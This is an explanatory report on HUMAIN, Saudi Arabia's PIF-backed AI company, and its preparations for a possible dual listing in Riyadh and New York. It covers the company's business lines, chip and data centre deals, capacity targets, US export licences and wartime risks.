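# HUMAIN's preparations for an initial public offering

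## What HUMAIN is and what going public means

HUMAIN is an artificial intelligence company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched in May 2025. On 5 September 2026, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote on LinkedIn that he was hiring a team to prepare the company for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. The post gave no timetable or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), though Amin had said in October 2025 that he wanted HUMAIN on the stock market within three to four years.

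HUMAIN launched on 12 May 2025, so it was about 16 months old when Amin wrote his post. Martin (2026), in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, called it "barely two-year-old". The difference matters for a listing because investors judge a company largely on its past accounts, and HUMAIN had not yet completed a full calendar year.

### Four lines of business

HUMAIN describes itself as a "full-stack" company, meaning that it wants to supply everything a customer needs to use AI, from the building that houses the computers to the program on an employee's screen. Different customers pay for each part of the business, which HUMAIN's website lists as infrastructure, cloud, models and applications. Its press releases list data centres separately and group computing infrastructure with cloud.

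A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. HUMAIN leases such sites to AI companies and to "hyperscalers", the few firms that run cloud services on a global scale (Fortune, 2025). In *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, Amin told Martin (2026) that HUMAIN builds to a hyperscaler's specification and the hyperscaler buys the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. In effect, the hyperscaler rents only a powered, cooled building. Amin added that lenders and investors ask first about the "offtaker", the customer who has committed to buy the capacity, and that he tries to match construction to such commitments.

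The industry measures a data centre by the electrical power it can draw. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had a capacity of 467 megawatts (MW) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, is more than twice that total. HUMAIN plans 3 GW by 2030, according to a press release reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Amin told Martin that the industry spends $11 million to $12 million on each megawatt, which puts 3 GW at $33 billion to $36 billion. Capacity is only the maximum power a data centre can draw, so it doesn't show how many chips the owner has installed or how many of them are earning money.

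HUMAIN's computing infrastructure and cloud business rents out chips that the company owns, typically to customers that have AI work to run but would rather not buy hardware. One of its first customers is the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses HUMAIN's cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, Middle East AI News reported in September 2026. HUMAIN put utilisation of the cluster above 90%. That is a good sign for demand, but a limited one, because the company plans to have only about 35 MW of this cloud running by mid-2027, a little over 1% of its 3 GW target.

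Other customers are AI and software companies. HUMAIN agreed in July 2026 to set aside at least 50 MW of computing capacity for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reported that the American software company Adobe is moving some of its regional AI work onto HUMAIN's machines. HUMAIN also reaches customers through partners. The San Francisco cloud company Together AI announced that the two would build a 250 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia and offer computing to developers and businesses worldwide. Semafor reported that in August 2025 only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing came from inside the kingdom.

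HUMAIN's best-known model is ALLaM, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text). HUMAIN developed it with SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority. Fortune reported that ALLaM's designers wanted it to outperform competitors in Arabic and to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics. HUMAIN Chat, a chatbot launched in August 2025, uses ALLaM. A year later, HUMAIN agreed with Microsoft to offer the model through Microsoft's AI services.

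Most paying customers for models are businesses and developers, who connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and usually pay by use. Other developers made much of what HUMAIN sells this way. Amin told Martin that he wants the company to be a marketplace for open models, which anyone can download and run with their developers' permission. He was modest about ALLaM, which HUMAIN trained on about 4,000 GPUs, compared with the hundreds of thousands he said OpenAI has, and he valued the project partly for what it taught his staff. In September 2026 HUMAIN presented another Arabic model, humain-m3, which it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). An investor would want to know how much of its income from models HUMAIN passes on to their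 developers.

HUMAIN's main application product is HUMAIN One, a platform on which AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) do office work. HUMAIN is trying it internally, with more than 150 agents handling functions such as payroll and business travel, Amin said at a PIF forum covered by Zawya. Customers can pay by usage, buy computing in advance or take a licence for each user, according to Aboalsaud (2026), *Dawn of a new AI economy with enterprise agent marketplace*. Outside developers can publish agents on the platform's marketplace and take a share of the revenue, as in a phone's app store. The first American customer was Turing, an AI company that is also helping HUMAIN build the marketplace, so its business is weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected buyer's would be. HUMAIN has also unveiled laptops called Horizon, which would bring in revenue through ordinary sales.

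These businesses would have very different accounts. A data centre costs billions before the first tenant moves in and then brings in fairly steady rent. Software needs far less construction, but HUMAIN has to compete with established American and Chinese suppliers for each customer.

### The fund, the crown prince and the chief executive

A sovereign wealth fund invests money on behalf of a state. The Saudi government created PIF in 1971, and it is now among the largest such funds. PIF (2026) reported assets of more than $900 billion, with revenue of $120 billion and a net profit of $17 billion for 2025. Its assets nevertheless fell by $10 billion over the year, the first fall this decade, according to Semafor's *PIF’s assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026).

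PIF buys stakes in existing businesses and also founds companies in industries that the government wants to develop. In its announcement of HUMAIN's launch, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), PIF said it had founded 103 such companies since 2017. PIF founded HUMAIN, has provided much of its money, and has placed existing Saudi AI businesses under it. It owned all of HUMAIN at the launch and has held 51% since November 2026, when the state-controlled oil company Aramco took the other 49%.

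Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both HUMAIN and its controlling shareholder, PIF. When Martin asked whether HUMAIN would raise its data centre target, Amin described a careful balance between construction and customers, then said that if the crown prince asked him to go faster, "I will absolutely accelerate." Outside investors with small stakes would rely on the board to weigh such a request against the interests of all shareholders.

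Amin is a Jordanian-American engineer who made his career in mobile telecommunications. He studied electrical engineering and physics at Portland State University, and worked for the operator T-Mobile and the Indian operator Reliance Jio. Published biographies disagree about another early job. Webex's *Momentum & AI* lists him as a vice president at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, while the Riyadh technology conference LEAP lists him as group chief technology officer of the Indian operator Bharti Airtel. In August 2021 he launched Rakuten Symphony, which sells network technology to telecom operators, for the Japanese group Rakuten. He became chief executive of the group's mobile operator, Rakuten Mobile, in 2022, and then ran Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology subsidiary, before taking over HUMAIN in May 2025. All three companies he headed before HUMAIN belonged to larger groups,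 and only the parent companies were listed on the stock market.

### How a company goes public

A private company has few owners, and outsiders usually see little of its finances. After an IPO, anyone with access to the exchange can buy its shares, and the company has to publish its results regularly. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital in the Middle East and Africa at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a listing could give HUMAIN permanent capital, since a company doesn't have to repay shareholders as it would a bank. HUMAIN could also borrow at lower rates, because lenders charge less when a company has audited disclosure and a public credit record. But Davis saw a difficulty with listing in 2029, when HUMAIN would be in the middle of construction and most of its spending would be still to come.

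First, finance staff bring the revenue, costs and debts of every subsidiary under one set of accounting rules, and independent auditors check the result. This tends to take longer in a company that grew out of several older businesses, as HUMAIN did. Meanwhile, managers work out how to explain to investors what the company sells, why profits should grow and what could go wrong. The team that Amin advertised for belongs to this early stage.

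Next, the company appoints investment banks to advise on timing and value and to find buyers. Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, picked Morgan Stanley to lead its offering, filed its paperwork and arranged to meet investors in March 2026, with a listing possible as soon as April, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Said to Tap Morgan Stanley for IPO Return* (2026). These late stages are quick, but "preparations" can also refer to much earlier work. Bloomberg's *Dubai Property Developer Binghatti Prepares For Possible IPO* (2025) reported that Binghatti had started preparing while it was still looking for banks.

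The company writes a prospectus with its banks and lawyers. This is the legal document investors rely on, and it contains the audited accounts, a description of the business, the risks and the intended use of the money. A prospectus for HUMAIN would have to separate income it already earns from projects it has only announced. The company submits the prospectus to the market regulator, which is the Capital Market Authority in Saudi Arabia and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the United States. The regulator checks that investors get the information the law requires, but its approval doesn't mean the shares are worth buying. Filing does not guarantee a listing either. Cerebras, for example, withdrew an earlier filing in October 2025.

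Next, managers present the company to large investors, the banks collect orders, and together they set the share price. For example, Bitari, a small company that hosts Bitcoin-mining computers in Texas, filed in August 2026 to sell 4.3 million shares at $7 each, which would raise about $30 million and value the whole company at $302 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *Bitcoin mining hosting services provider Bitari files for a $30 million IPO* (2026). Investors would be buying about a tenth of the company. Once trading begins, the new owners can sell their shares on the exchange, and the price moves with supply and demand. The company receives no money from those trades.

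Who receives the money from the IPO depends on which shares are sold. If Bitari creates and sells 4.3 million new shares, it receives the $30 million, less fees, and the earlier owners' combined holding falls from 100% to about 90%. If a founder instead sells the same number of existing shares, the founder receives the money and Bitari gets nothing. Many offerings combine the two. For HUMAIN, selling new shares would help pay for data centres, while the money from existing shares would go to PIF or Aramco.

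A company's free float is the part that outside investors hold and can freely trade. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi’s Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund* that the Saudi firm Mutlaq Al Ghowairi Contracting planned to offer a 30% stake, worth up to $800 million, before it postponed the sale in June 2026. If outside investors had bought the whole stake, the free float would have been 30%. When the float is small, few shares change hands and one large order can move the price sharply.

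Amin told reporters in October 2025 that he hoped to list in Riyadh "and in Nasdaq as well", Arabian Business reported. This would be a dual listing, in which the same company's shares trade on two exchanges, here Riyadh's and Nasdaq, one of the two big New York exchanges. The Saudi riyal is fixed at 3.75 to the dollar, so a share that cost 75 riyals in Riyadh should cost about $20 in New York. If the prices drifted apart, and investors could move shares between the two markets, traders would buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one until the gap closed. A second exchange gives a company access to more investors, but Hancock noted that firms with dual listings have typically faced higher compliance costs and heavier reporting duties.

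## May to October 2025: the launch and the first plan to list

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, the day before President Donald Trump attended an investment forum in Riyadh. FTI Consulting, which distributes material for PIF in the United States, sent out the press release, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025), with a note that began "As you prepare for President Trump's visit".

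Fortune (2025) reported that the forum's guests included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Lisa Su of its rival AMD, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Trump wanted Saudi Arabia to invest $1 trillion in the United States, $400 billion more than the crown prince had promised in January. A new state company that planned to buy American chips in bulk therefore suited both governments.

PIF gave HUMAIN the job of streamlining "various data center initiatives" and buying hardware. It also transferred its existing company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), to HUMAIN. SCAI (2025) announced the move on its website as "more than a merger". The transfer probably came some time after the launch, because PIF and Aramco still called it recent in a joint statement in late October 2025.

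Several of Amin's senior managers also came from Saudi AI bodies. George Nazi, who ran applications, had worked at SCAI and Google Cloud, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Former Rakuten CEO Tareq Amin Leads Saudi AI Infrastructure Firm Humain*. Yaser Al-Onaizan, the deputy chief executive, had led the work on large language models at the National Center for AI, where the technology chief, Khalid Alodhaibi, had also worked. Jeff Thomas, the head of data centres, came from the private sector, where he had founded Ark Data Centres. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* listed Samih Elhage as chief financial and operations officer, though the outlet got its list of managers from HUMAIN's AI assistant.

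### The deals of May 2025

Five American technology companies announced deals with HUMAIN around the time of the forum. The table below draws on announcements from NVIDIA (2025), AMD (2025), Qualcomm (2025), Cisco (2025) and Amazon, whose *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* covers the deal with its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Company | What it would supply | Announced size | How firm the wording was |
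|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | AI chips and networking | Up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 chips; no price | "Strategic partnership" with a "projected" capacity |
| AMD | AI chips and software | 500 MW over five years; up to $10 billion from the two companies together | "Agreement" with a maximum sum and no minimum |
| Amazon (AWS) | AI servers and cloud services | More than $5 billion from the two companies together; no capacity | "Plans to invest" |
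| Qualcomm | Chips for data centres and devices | None given | Memorandum of understanding |
| Cisco | Networking and security equipment | None given | "Initiative" lasting several years |

A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties hope to do without obliging them to do it, and in Qualcomm's the companies only "intend" to work together. AMD's announcement had the firmest wording, that the two companies "will invest" "up to" $10 billion, but they could spend far less and still keep to the agreement. The companies may have signed binding contracts that they didn't publish, but none of the five deals as announced included a minimum purchase, so an outsider could not count any of them as a firm order.

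The NVIDIA and AMD deals would together bring 1 GW of capacity. NVIDIA expected HUMAIN to install "several hundred thousand" chips over five years. The first 18,000 would go into a 50 MW site, a tenth of the capacity planned under the NVIDIA deal, according to RCR Wireless News' *Humain to launch $10 billion AI fund*. Under the AMD deal, HUMAIN would provide the buildings, power and fibre connections, and AMD would provide the chips and software. Neither company said how they would divide the cost. AMD also warned its shareholders that export rules and licensing requirements could disrupt its plans. American companies need a US government licence to ship advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia.

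RCR Wireless News put the combined value of the NVIDIA, AMD, AWS and Qualcomm deals at $23 billion. The companies' announcements account for about $15 billion of that, with up to $10 billion from the AMD deal and a little over $5 billion from the AWS deal. The other $8 billion or so would have to come from the NVIDIA and Qualcomm deals, whose announcements gave no dollar value.

The AWS money was for an "AI Zone", a group of AI data centres and services in the kingdom, and came on top of $5.3 billion that Amazon was already spending on ordinary cloud facilities there. Six months later, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) still described the investment as a "joint plan" and the zone as "planned". The Qualcomm deal became more specific in October 2025, but it was still not an order. Qualcomm (2025) announced that HUMAIN was "targeting" 200 MW of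 Qualcomm equipment, starting in 2026.

Amin's plans went well beyond these deals. In late May he told the Financial Times that HUMAIN would build 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, at a cost of $77 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund*. That is about $11.7 million per megawatt, in line with the figure he later gave as the industry's usual cost. He also wanted the kingdom to handle 7% of the world's AI model training by 2030, according to Arab News' *PIF’s HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025), though he may have meant HUMAIN alone.

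Sixteen days after HUMAIN's launch, Semafor's *Saudi's AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025) reported that the company was seeking investment from large American technology companies and discussing joint projects with OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. HUMAIN also planned to invest $10 billion in start-ups through its own fund.

### "This company must be listed"

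Amin first spoke publicly about a listing on 28 October 2025, at the Future Investment Initiative (FII), a large annual investment conference in Riyadh. He was answering a newspaper reporter's question, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Humain CEO Targets Dual IPO Within Three to Four Years*, so HUMAIN had not necessarily prepared an announcement. Maccioni (2025) covered the news conference for Reuters in *Saudi AI firm Humain eyes dual listing on Saudi, NASDAQ exchanges*, and quoted Amin as having "no doubt in three to four years, this company must be listed" and hoping for a listing "here and in the NASDAQ as well".

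Other outlets worded the first part differently. Scaria wrote "needs to be listed" in Zawya, while The Jerusalem Post wrote "will be listed", which makes it a forecast rather than a requirement. "Must" is the most likely wording, because Issa also uses it in *AI firm Humain targets dual IPO in Saudi Arabia and US*. Amin described the American listing only as a hope.

The reports also disagree about which American exchange he meant. Maccioni and Asharq Al-Awsat have Nasdaq. Argaam's *HUMAIN aims for dual listing on Tadawul, NYSE in 3-4 years* (2025) and Arab News' *Saudi AI firm Humain targets dual listing on Tadawul, NYSE* (2025) have the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq's main rival. (Tadawul is the Saudi Exchange in Riyadh.)

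The evidence for Nasdaq is much better. Maccioni quotes Amin naming it, whereas neither Argaam nor Arab News quotes him naming the New York Stock Exchange. Argaam also says Amin made his remarks to Asharq Al-Awsat, whose own article names Nasdaq. Arab News cites an interview with "Asharq", which may have been a separate conversation, so Amin could have given a different answer there. A translator or editor may also have turned "a New York exchange" into the New York Stock Exchange. The difference had little practical effect in 2025, as the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates both exchanges and HUMAIN had not announced an application to either.

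Three to four years from 28 October 2025 gives a window from late October 2028 to late October 2029. Some later reports shortened this to "by 2029", as Martin did in September 2026. That could mean before 2029 begins, which would leave only the first two months of Amin's window, or before 2029 ends, which would add two months to it. Headlines that said "within four years" left out the three-year minimum, which made an earlier listing sound more likely than Amin had suggested.

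Amin told the conference that HUMAIN's ambition was "really, really massive". Asharq Al-Awsat reported that he wanted it to become the world's third-largest AI provider. Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions* described the aim as ranking behind the United States and China in AI infrastructure. These goals differ because the second compares HUMAIN with countries rather than companies. Scaria reported a target of about 6 GW of data centres, roughly the figure Amin had given in May for 2034.

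Amin said that an infrastructure fund, with a major conglomerate taking part, would finance the data centres, according to Scaria. But he also told Asharq that HUMAIN had "sufficient funding to support all our operational and expansion needs", Arab News reported. He may have meant only HUMAIN's own operations, and not the far more expensive data centres. He also said that one of HUMAIN's main chip suppliers was considering an investment in the company. He didn't name it, but Issa listed the suppliers as NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Groq, an American designer of AI chips.

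Amin described two safeguards against building too much, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. HUMAIN would find customers for a data centre before starting construction, and its board would approve only projects that met a set internal rate of return (the yearly return a project should earn on the money invested). An outside shareholder would want these rules but could not easily assess them, because Amin did not give the required rate or name the customers.

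### Data centres, an operating system and a chatbot

On the same day, HUMAIN announced a data centre project with AirTrunk, which builds and runs large data centres across the Asia-Pacific region. The investment firm Blackstone and Canada's public pension fund manager bought AirTrunk in 2024, in a deal that valued it at more than 24 billion Australian dollars. The first project would be a campus in Saudi Arabia costing about $3 billion, according to Blackstone (2025). AirTrunk and Blackstone would lead the development, and the partners would pay for it with equity and debt.

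At the industry's usual cost, $3 billion would build roughly 250 to 270 MW of capacity, if the sum covers the buildings and power supply but not the chips. This is only a rough guide, as the partners did not announce a capacity, a site, an opening date or how much each would contribute. Blackstone said they had "agreed to establish" a partnership, and AirTrunk's lawyers at Kirkland &amp; Ellis, in *Kirkland Advises Blackstone-Backed AirTrunk on Strategic Partnership with HUMAIN* (2025), likewise described an agreement "to form" one.

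Amin said in an interview that the project would probably grow and might bring in the asset manager BlackRock, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025). EnterpriseAM also named the investment firms KKR and DigitalBridge as possible partners. AirTrunk's involvement was useful evidence for a future listing, because it suggested that an experienced private company saw a business in Saudi data centres. The evidence would be stronger once AirTrunk had invested its money.

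The main product launch was HUMAIN One, which the company then presented as a computer operating system. Users would say what they wanted and AI agents would carry it out, instead of users clicking icons to open separate programs. A spokesperson called such systems an eventual alternative to Windows and macOS, according to Reuters' *Saudi startup Humain to launch new AI-based operating system* (2025). Campaign Middle East's *HUMAIN unveils HUMAIN ONE* reported that HUMAIN One was built on ALLaM and on software that coordinates the agents. Saejong Lee, the head of the product, demonstrated it live at the conference. A month earlier, HUMAIN had introduced the Horizon Pro, a laptop designed to run the system.

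Amin gave no user or revenue figures for HUMAIN One, so it is unclear how many people were using it. Asharq Al-Awsat says in one place that the system was "available to government entities" and in another that all Saudi government agencies had already deployed it, but even an agency that had deployed it might have had few employees using it. Three organisations affiliated with PIF were also trying it. All of these customers belonged to the Saudi state or had ties to the fund that owned HUMAIN, so their use was weak evidence that an independent business would pay for it.

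Amin said HUMAIN Chat had 300,000 active users in Saudi Arabia about two months after its launch, and that HUMAIN was aiming to enter five new markets by December, Arab News reported. That was a reasonable start, though less than 1% of the country's population of about 35 million. The article doesn't define "active", which can mean anything from daily use to a single visit in a month. Amin did not say whether any of the users paid.

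PIF and Aramco also signed a non-binding term sheet that day for Aramco to buy a minority stake in HUMAIN. This led to Aramco's purchase of a 49% stake in November 2026.

### A listing target after five months

HUMAIN was five and a half months old when Amin set his target. It had published no accounts, so outsiders could not tell how much it earned or what its shares might be worth. To sell shares to the public, Amin would also need the approval of the crown prince and of PIF, which was then still HUMAIN's sole owner.

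The target was probably more useful to HUMAIN in its search for private investors. A chip supplier that bought a small stake in a state-owned company would want to know how it could later sell that stake, and a stock market listing is a common way to do so. Amin mentioned the supplier's interest at the same conference but did not connect it with the listing.

A delay of three to four years also made sense for such a young company. HUMAIN's first full calendar year would be 2026, so if it listed in October 2028, at the start of Amin's window, it could show investors full-year results for 2026 and 2027. Waiting until October 2029 would add results for 2028. Either date would fall before the 2030 deadline for HUMAIN's first 1.9 GW of data centres, so investors would have to value some sites still under construction.

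## November 2025 to September 2026: chips, data centres and customers

In the year after Amin set his listing target, HUMAIN won American approval to import advanced chips and opened a cluster of AMD's chips to customers. By September 2026 it had data centres under construction at three sites, but most of its planned capacity had only been announced.

### What HUMAIN has built

The table shows HUMAIN's main projects in early September 2026. It draws on Amazon, the technology site Techstrong.it, Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*, Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*, NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt* (2026) and Hancock's *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15 billion tech deals* (2026). The row on Al Moammar Information Systems, a large Saudi IT company, comes from Hancock's article on the IPO plan.

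| Project | Capacity | State in September 2026 | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of Groq chips | Not published | Operating | Open since 2025 or earlier |
| Cluster of AMD chips | Not published | Operating | Open by August 2026 |
| Riyadh and Dammam | 250 MW together | Under construction | Early 2027 |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Under construction | 2028 |
| Project with Al Moammar | 250 MW, possibly 1 GW later | In development | None given |
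| Data centre with Together AI | 250 MW | Announced | Chips due by 2027 |
| Data centre for xAI | 50 MW, growing to 500 MW | Announced | None given |
| AI Zone with AWS | Up to 50 MW | Announced | 2028 |
| More AMD equipment | Up to 250 MW | Announced | From the second half of 2027 |

The AMD cluster is the best evidence that HUMAIN can deliver a working service. It uses AMD MI355X chips and Cisco networking equipment, and customers rent it to train and run AI models. TradeArabia's *$15bn technology investments, partnerships announced as LEAP opens* described it as AMD's largest inference cluster (one for running trained models) outside the United States. It probably draws less than the 35 MW HUMAIN plans for its whole cloud by mid-2027.

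The Groq hub is older. In August 2025, HUMAIN and Groq called it the world's largest inference site and said it had users in more than 130 countries. Amin told Semafor at the time that HUMAIN had sold all the capacity at its existing data centres and those under construction. The claim is hard to assess because HUMAIN had not disclosed how much capacity it had, and a few megawatts are far easier to sell out than a few hundred.

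HUMAIN's first large sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, are late. In August 2025 Amin said they would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). He had secured electricity for only one 100 MW data centre by then. A year later, Techstrong.it reported that HUMAIN expected the two sites to reach 250 MW by early 2027, which is a quarter more capacity than first planned, at least six months later. Part of either site may have opened earlier. The *Humain* entry for Riyadh in the Baxtel directory still lists the site as under construction, but it also keeps the old opening date, so it may be out of date.

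HUMAIN is working with the Saudi developer DataVolt at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast. HUMAIN's part of the project is 100 MW. The 1.5 GW campus and 360 MW first phase mentioned in their announcement of 31 August 2026 belong to DataVolt's wider plan.

Some of the announcements may describe the same buildings, so adding them up could count some capacity twice. Five plans include a figure of 250 MW: those for Riyadh and Dammam, for Together AI, for Al Moammar and for the next batch of AMD equipment, and a non-binding financing framework with the state lender Infra, which Trends MENA's *Saudi’s Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure* covered. A single data centre could have Al Moammar as its developer, Infra as its lender and AMD as its chip supplier. Together AI describes its data centre as new, so it is unlikely to overlap with Riyadh or Dammam, but the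 other plans could well overlap.

The projects in the table would total 1,400 MW, excluding the AMD equipment and the Infra framework, if the rest don't overlap and all reach their full initial size (500 MW for xAI). Only 350 MW of that was clearly under construction in September 2026. The total also excludes the AirTrunk campus, whose capacity is unknown.

### 1.9, 3 and 6 gigawatts

HUMAIN's first target was 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. By August 2025 the second figure had become 6 GW, probably through rounding. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* presented both numbers as targets for HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD alone. That is unlikely to be right, or at least it no longer applies, because the two companies now expect the venture to install up to 1 GW by 2030. (That is twice the 500 MW they announced in May 2025.)

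In early September 2026 HUMAIN was still using the original targets. Two months later, when Aramco completed its purchase, the target for 2030 was 3 GW. *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026) also reported this figure. HUMAIN does not appear to have explained the difference.

The simplest explanation is that HUMAIN raised its target by more than half when Aramco invested. Aramco contributed digital assets as well as cash, and these could include some data centre capacity, but probably not 1.1 GW, since all of Saudi Arabia had only 467 MW in early 2026. Alternatively, the 3 GW may include capacity that partners will own on sites HUMAIN helps to develop. An investor would need to know which explanation is right, because HUMAIN would earn much less from a partner's data centre than from its own.

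Either target would be very large for Saudi Arabia, whose 467 MW is about a quarter of 1.9 GW and less than a sixth of 3 GW. The country's data centre operators added about 400 MW between 2021 and early 2026. If HUMAIN has 250 MW in early 2027, it will have to add roughly 420 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, or 700 MW a year to reach 3 GW. The tracking site Saudi Compute puts HUMAIN's current pace at 50 MW a quarter, which would take it to only about 1 GW by then.

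Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) reported a forecast of 1 GW for the entire Saudi market in 2030. HUMAIN's new target alone is three times that. Forecasters often leave out projects that don't yet have financing or a construction date, so the forecast doesn't show that HUMAIN will fail, but it does show that they counted little of the announced capacity.

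Techstrong.it put the capacity of the whole Middle East at about 400 MW at the end of 2025, which is less than the official figure for Saudi Arabia alone a few months later. The regional estimate probably covers only data centres that rent space to other companies, for which Informa Connect cites a similar figure of about 500 MW. Informa Connect also distinguishes announced capacity from usable capacity, which is already built, connected to power, cooled and certified. HUMAIN's targets count as announced capacity until it publishes figures for usable capacity.

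### Permission to buy American chips

HUMAIN can build data centres without US approval, but it needs US export licences to equip them with NVIDIA's or AMD's best chips. The US government requires the licences largely to prevent China from obtaining the chips or using them remotely through data centres in other countries.

The exporter, usually the chipmaker or a company that builds servers, applies to the US Commerce Department for a licence, stating who will receive the chips, how many and what they are for. Officials from several departments then consider whether the buyer can keep the chips secure and whether anyone else might get access to them. If they approve the sale, the licence sets a maximum quantity and any conditions. The exporter has to apply again to export more.

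In August 2025 HUMAIN had permission from Saudi regulators to buy 18,000 NVIDIA chips, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025), but Amin said the purchase still depended on "the approval of the US government". In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to HUMAIN, subject to security and reporting requirements. Techstrong.it reported in September 2026 that HUMAIN had begun importing chips under the approval.

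NVIDIA's first 18,000 chips were meant for a 50 MW site, and Together AI's 250 MW data centre is supposed to hold 120,000. At those ratios, 35,000 chips would fill about 70 to 100 MW, so HUMAIN would need other chips or further licences to fill the 250 MW it expects to have in Riyadh and Dammam by early 2027.

HUMAIN's longer-term plans depend even more on US export approval. Together AI's 120,000 chips are more than three times the 35,000 approved. Saudi Compute reports that HUMAIN wants 600,000 NVIDIA chips over three years, about 17 times the approved number, which would fill roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW of data-centre capacity. The Commerce Department does not normally publish individual licences, so it may have approved more chips since November 2025 without this being publicly known. It is also unclear whether the AMD chips now in use count towards the 35,000.

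In July 2026 the United States moved the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia's main rival in the region, to "A:5", a group of countries, mostly close allies, that face lighter export controls. Saudi Arabia was not in the group in September 2026. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) explained that G42, the state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, unless it changes its structure.

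G42 can order chips when its buildings are ready, at least until its exemption ends, while HUMAIN has to build without knowing when the next approval will come. The owner of an empty data centre still has to pay interest on its loans. Customers may also prefer a supplier that can promise a delivery date. One analyst told Hancock that HUMAIN's search for outside investors was partly a way to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

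HUMAIN's work with Chinese companies could make such an arrangement harder. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) described the Arabic model that HUMAIN commissioned from MiniMax as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its ties with China while pursuing partnerships with American companies. Officials in Washington may well take the relationship into account when they judge whether HUMAIN will keep American technology out of Chinese hands, even though buying a model from a Chinese developer does not give that developer any chips.

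### Building during a war

The war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, and data centres soon became targets. In March, drones damaged three AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that in July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles. A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy".

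All of these sites were outside Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN said in September that its construction was on track despite the war. That may be true of the targets for 2030 and 2034, which leave plenty of time to catch up, but it is harder to accept for Riyadh and Dammam, which are delayed. HUMAIN has not given a reason for the delay. The war could have caused it by disrupting deliveries or keeping foreign workers away, but so could the wait for chips or electricity.

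The risk varies between sites. Dammam is on the Gulf coast, close to Bahrain, while Riyadh is well inland and Oxagon is on the other side of the country. Protective measures such as perimeter walls and server shielding would add about 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre, according to an estimate Fattah and colleagues obtained from a company that sells them. For 3 GW at the industry's usual cost, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion, which HUMAIN could probably afford over several years.

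Losing customers would be much worse. Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that the large American cloud companies would probably spread their data centres across more regions. Without long-term commitments from them, he said, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". After the March strikes, AWS had to move its customers' work to other parts of the world, which gives those customers a good reason to keep their most important systems elsewhere.

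Companies were still signing agreements, however. Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi cloud region would open in November 2026, and AWS planned to open its own in December. Khazna, the developer building G42's campus in Abu Dhabi, said it had seen no slowdown in demand. But a New York listing would require international investors, and Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data centre operators in the region, said some of them preferred to wait, while local investors had carried on.

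### LEAP and the $15 billion

The war also delayed the LEAP conference by four months, to 31 August 2026. HUMAIN was central to the conference, and most of the projects in the table above were either new or had new details.

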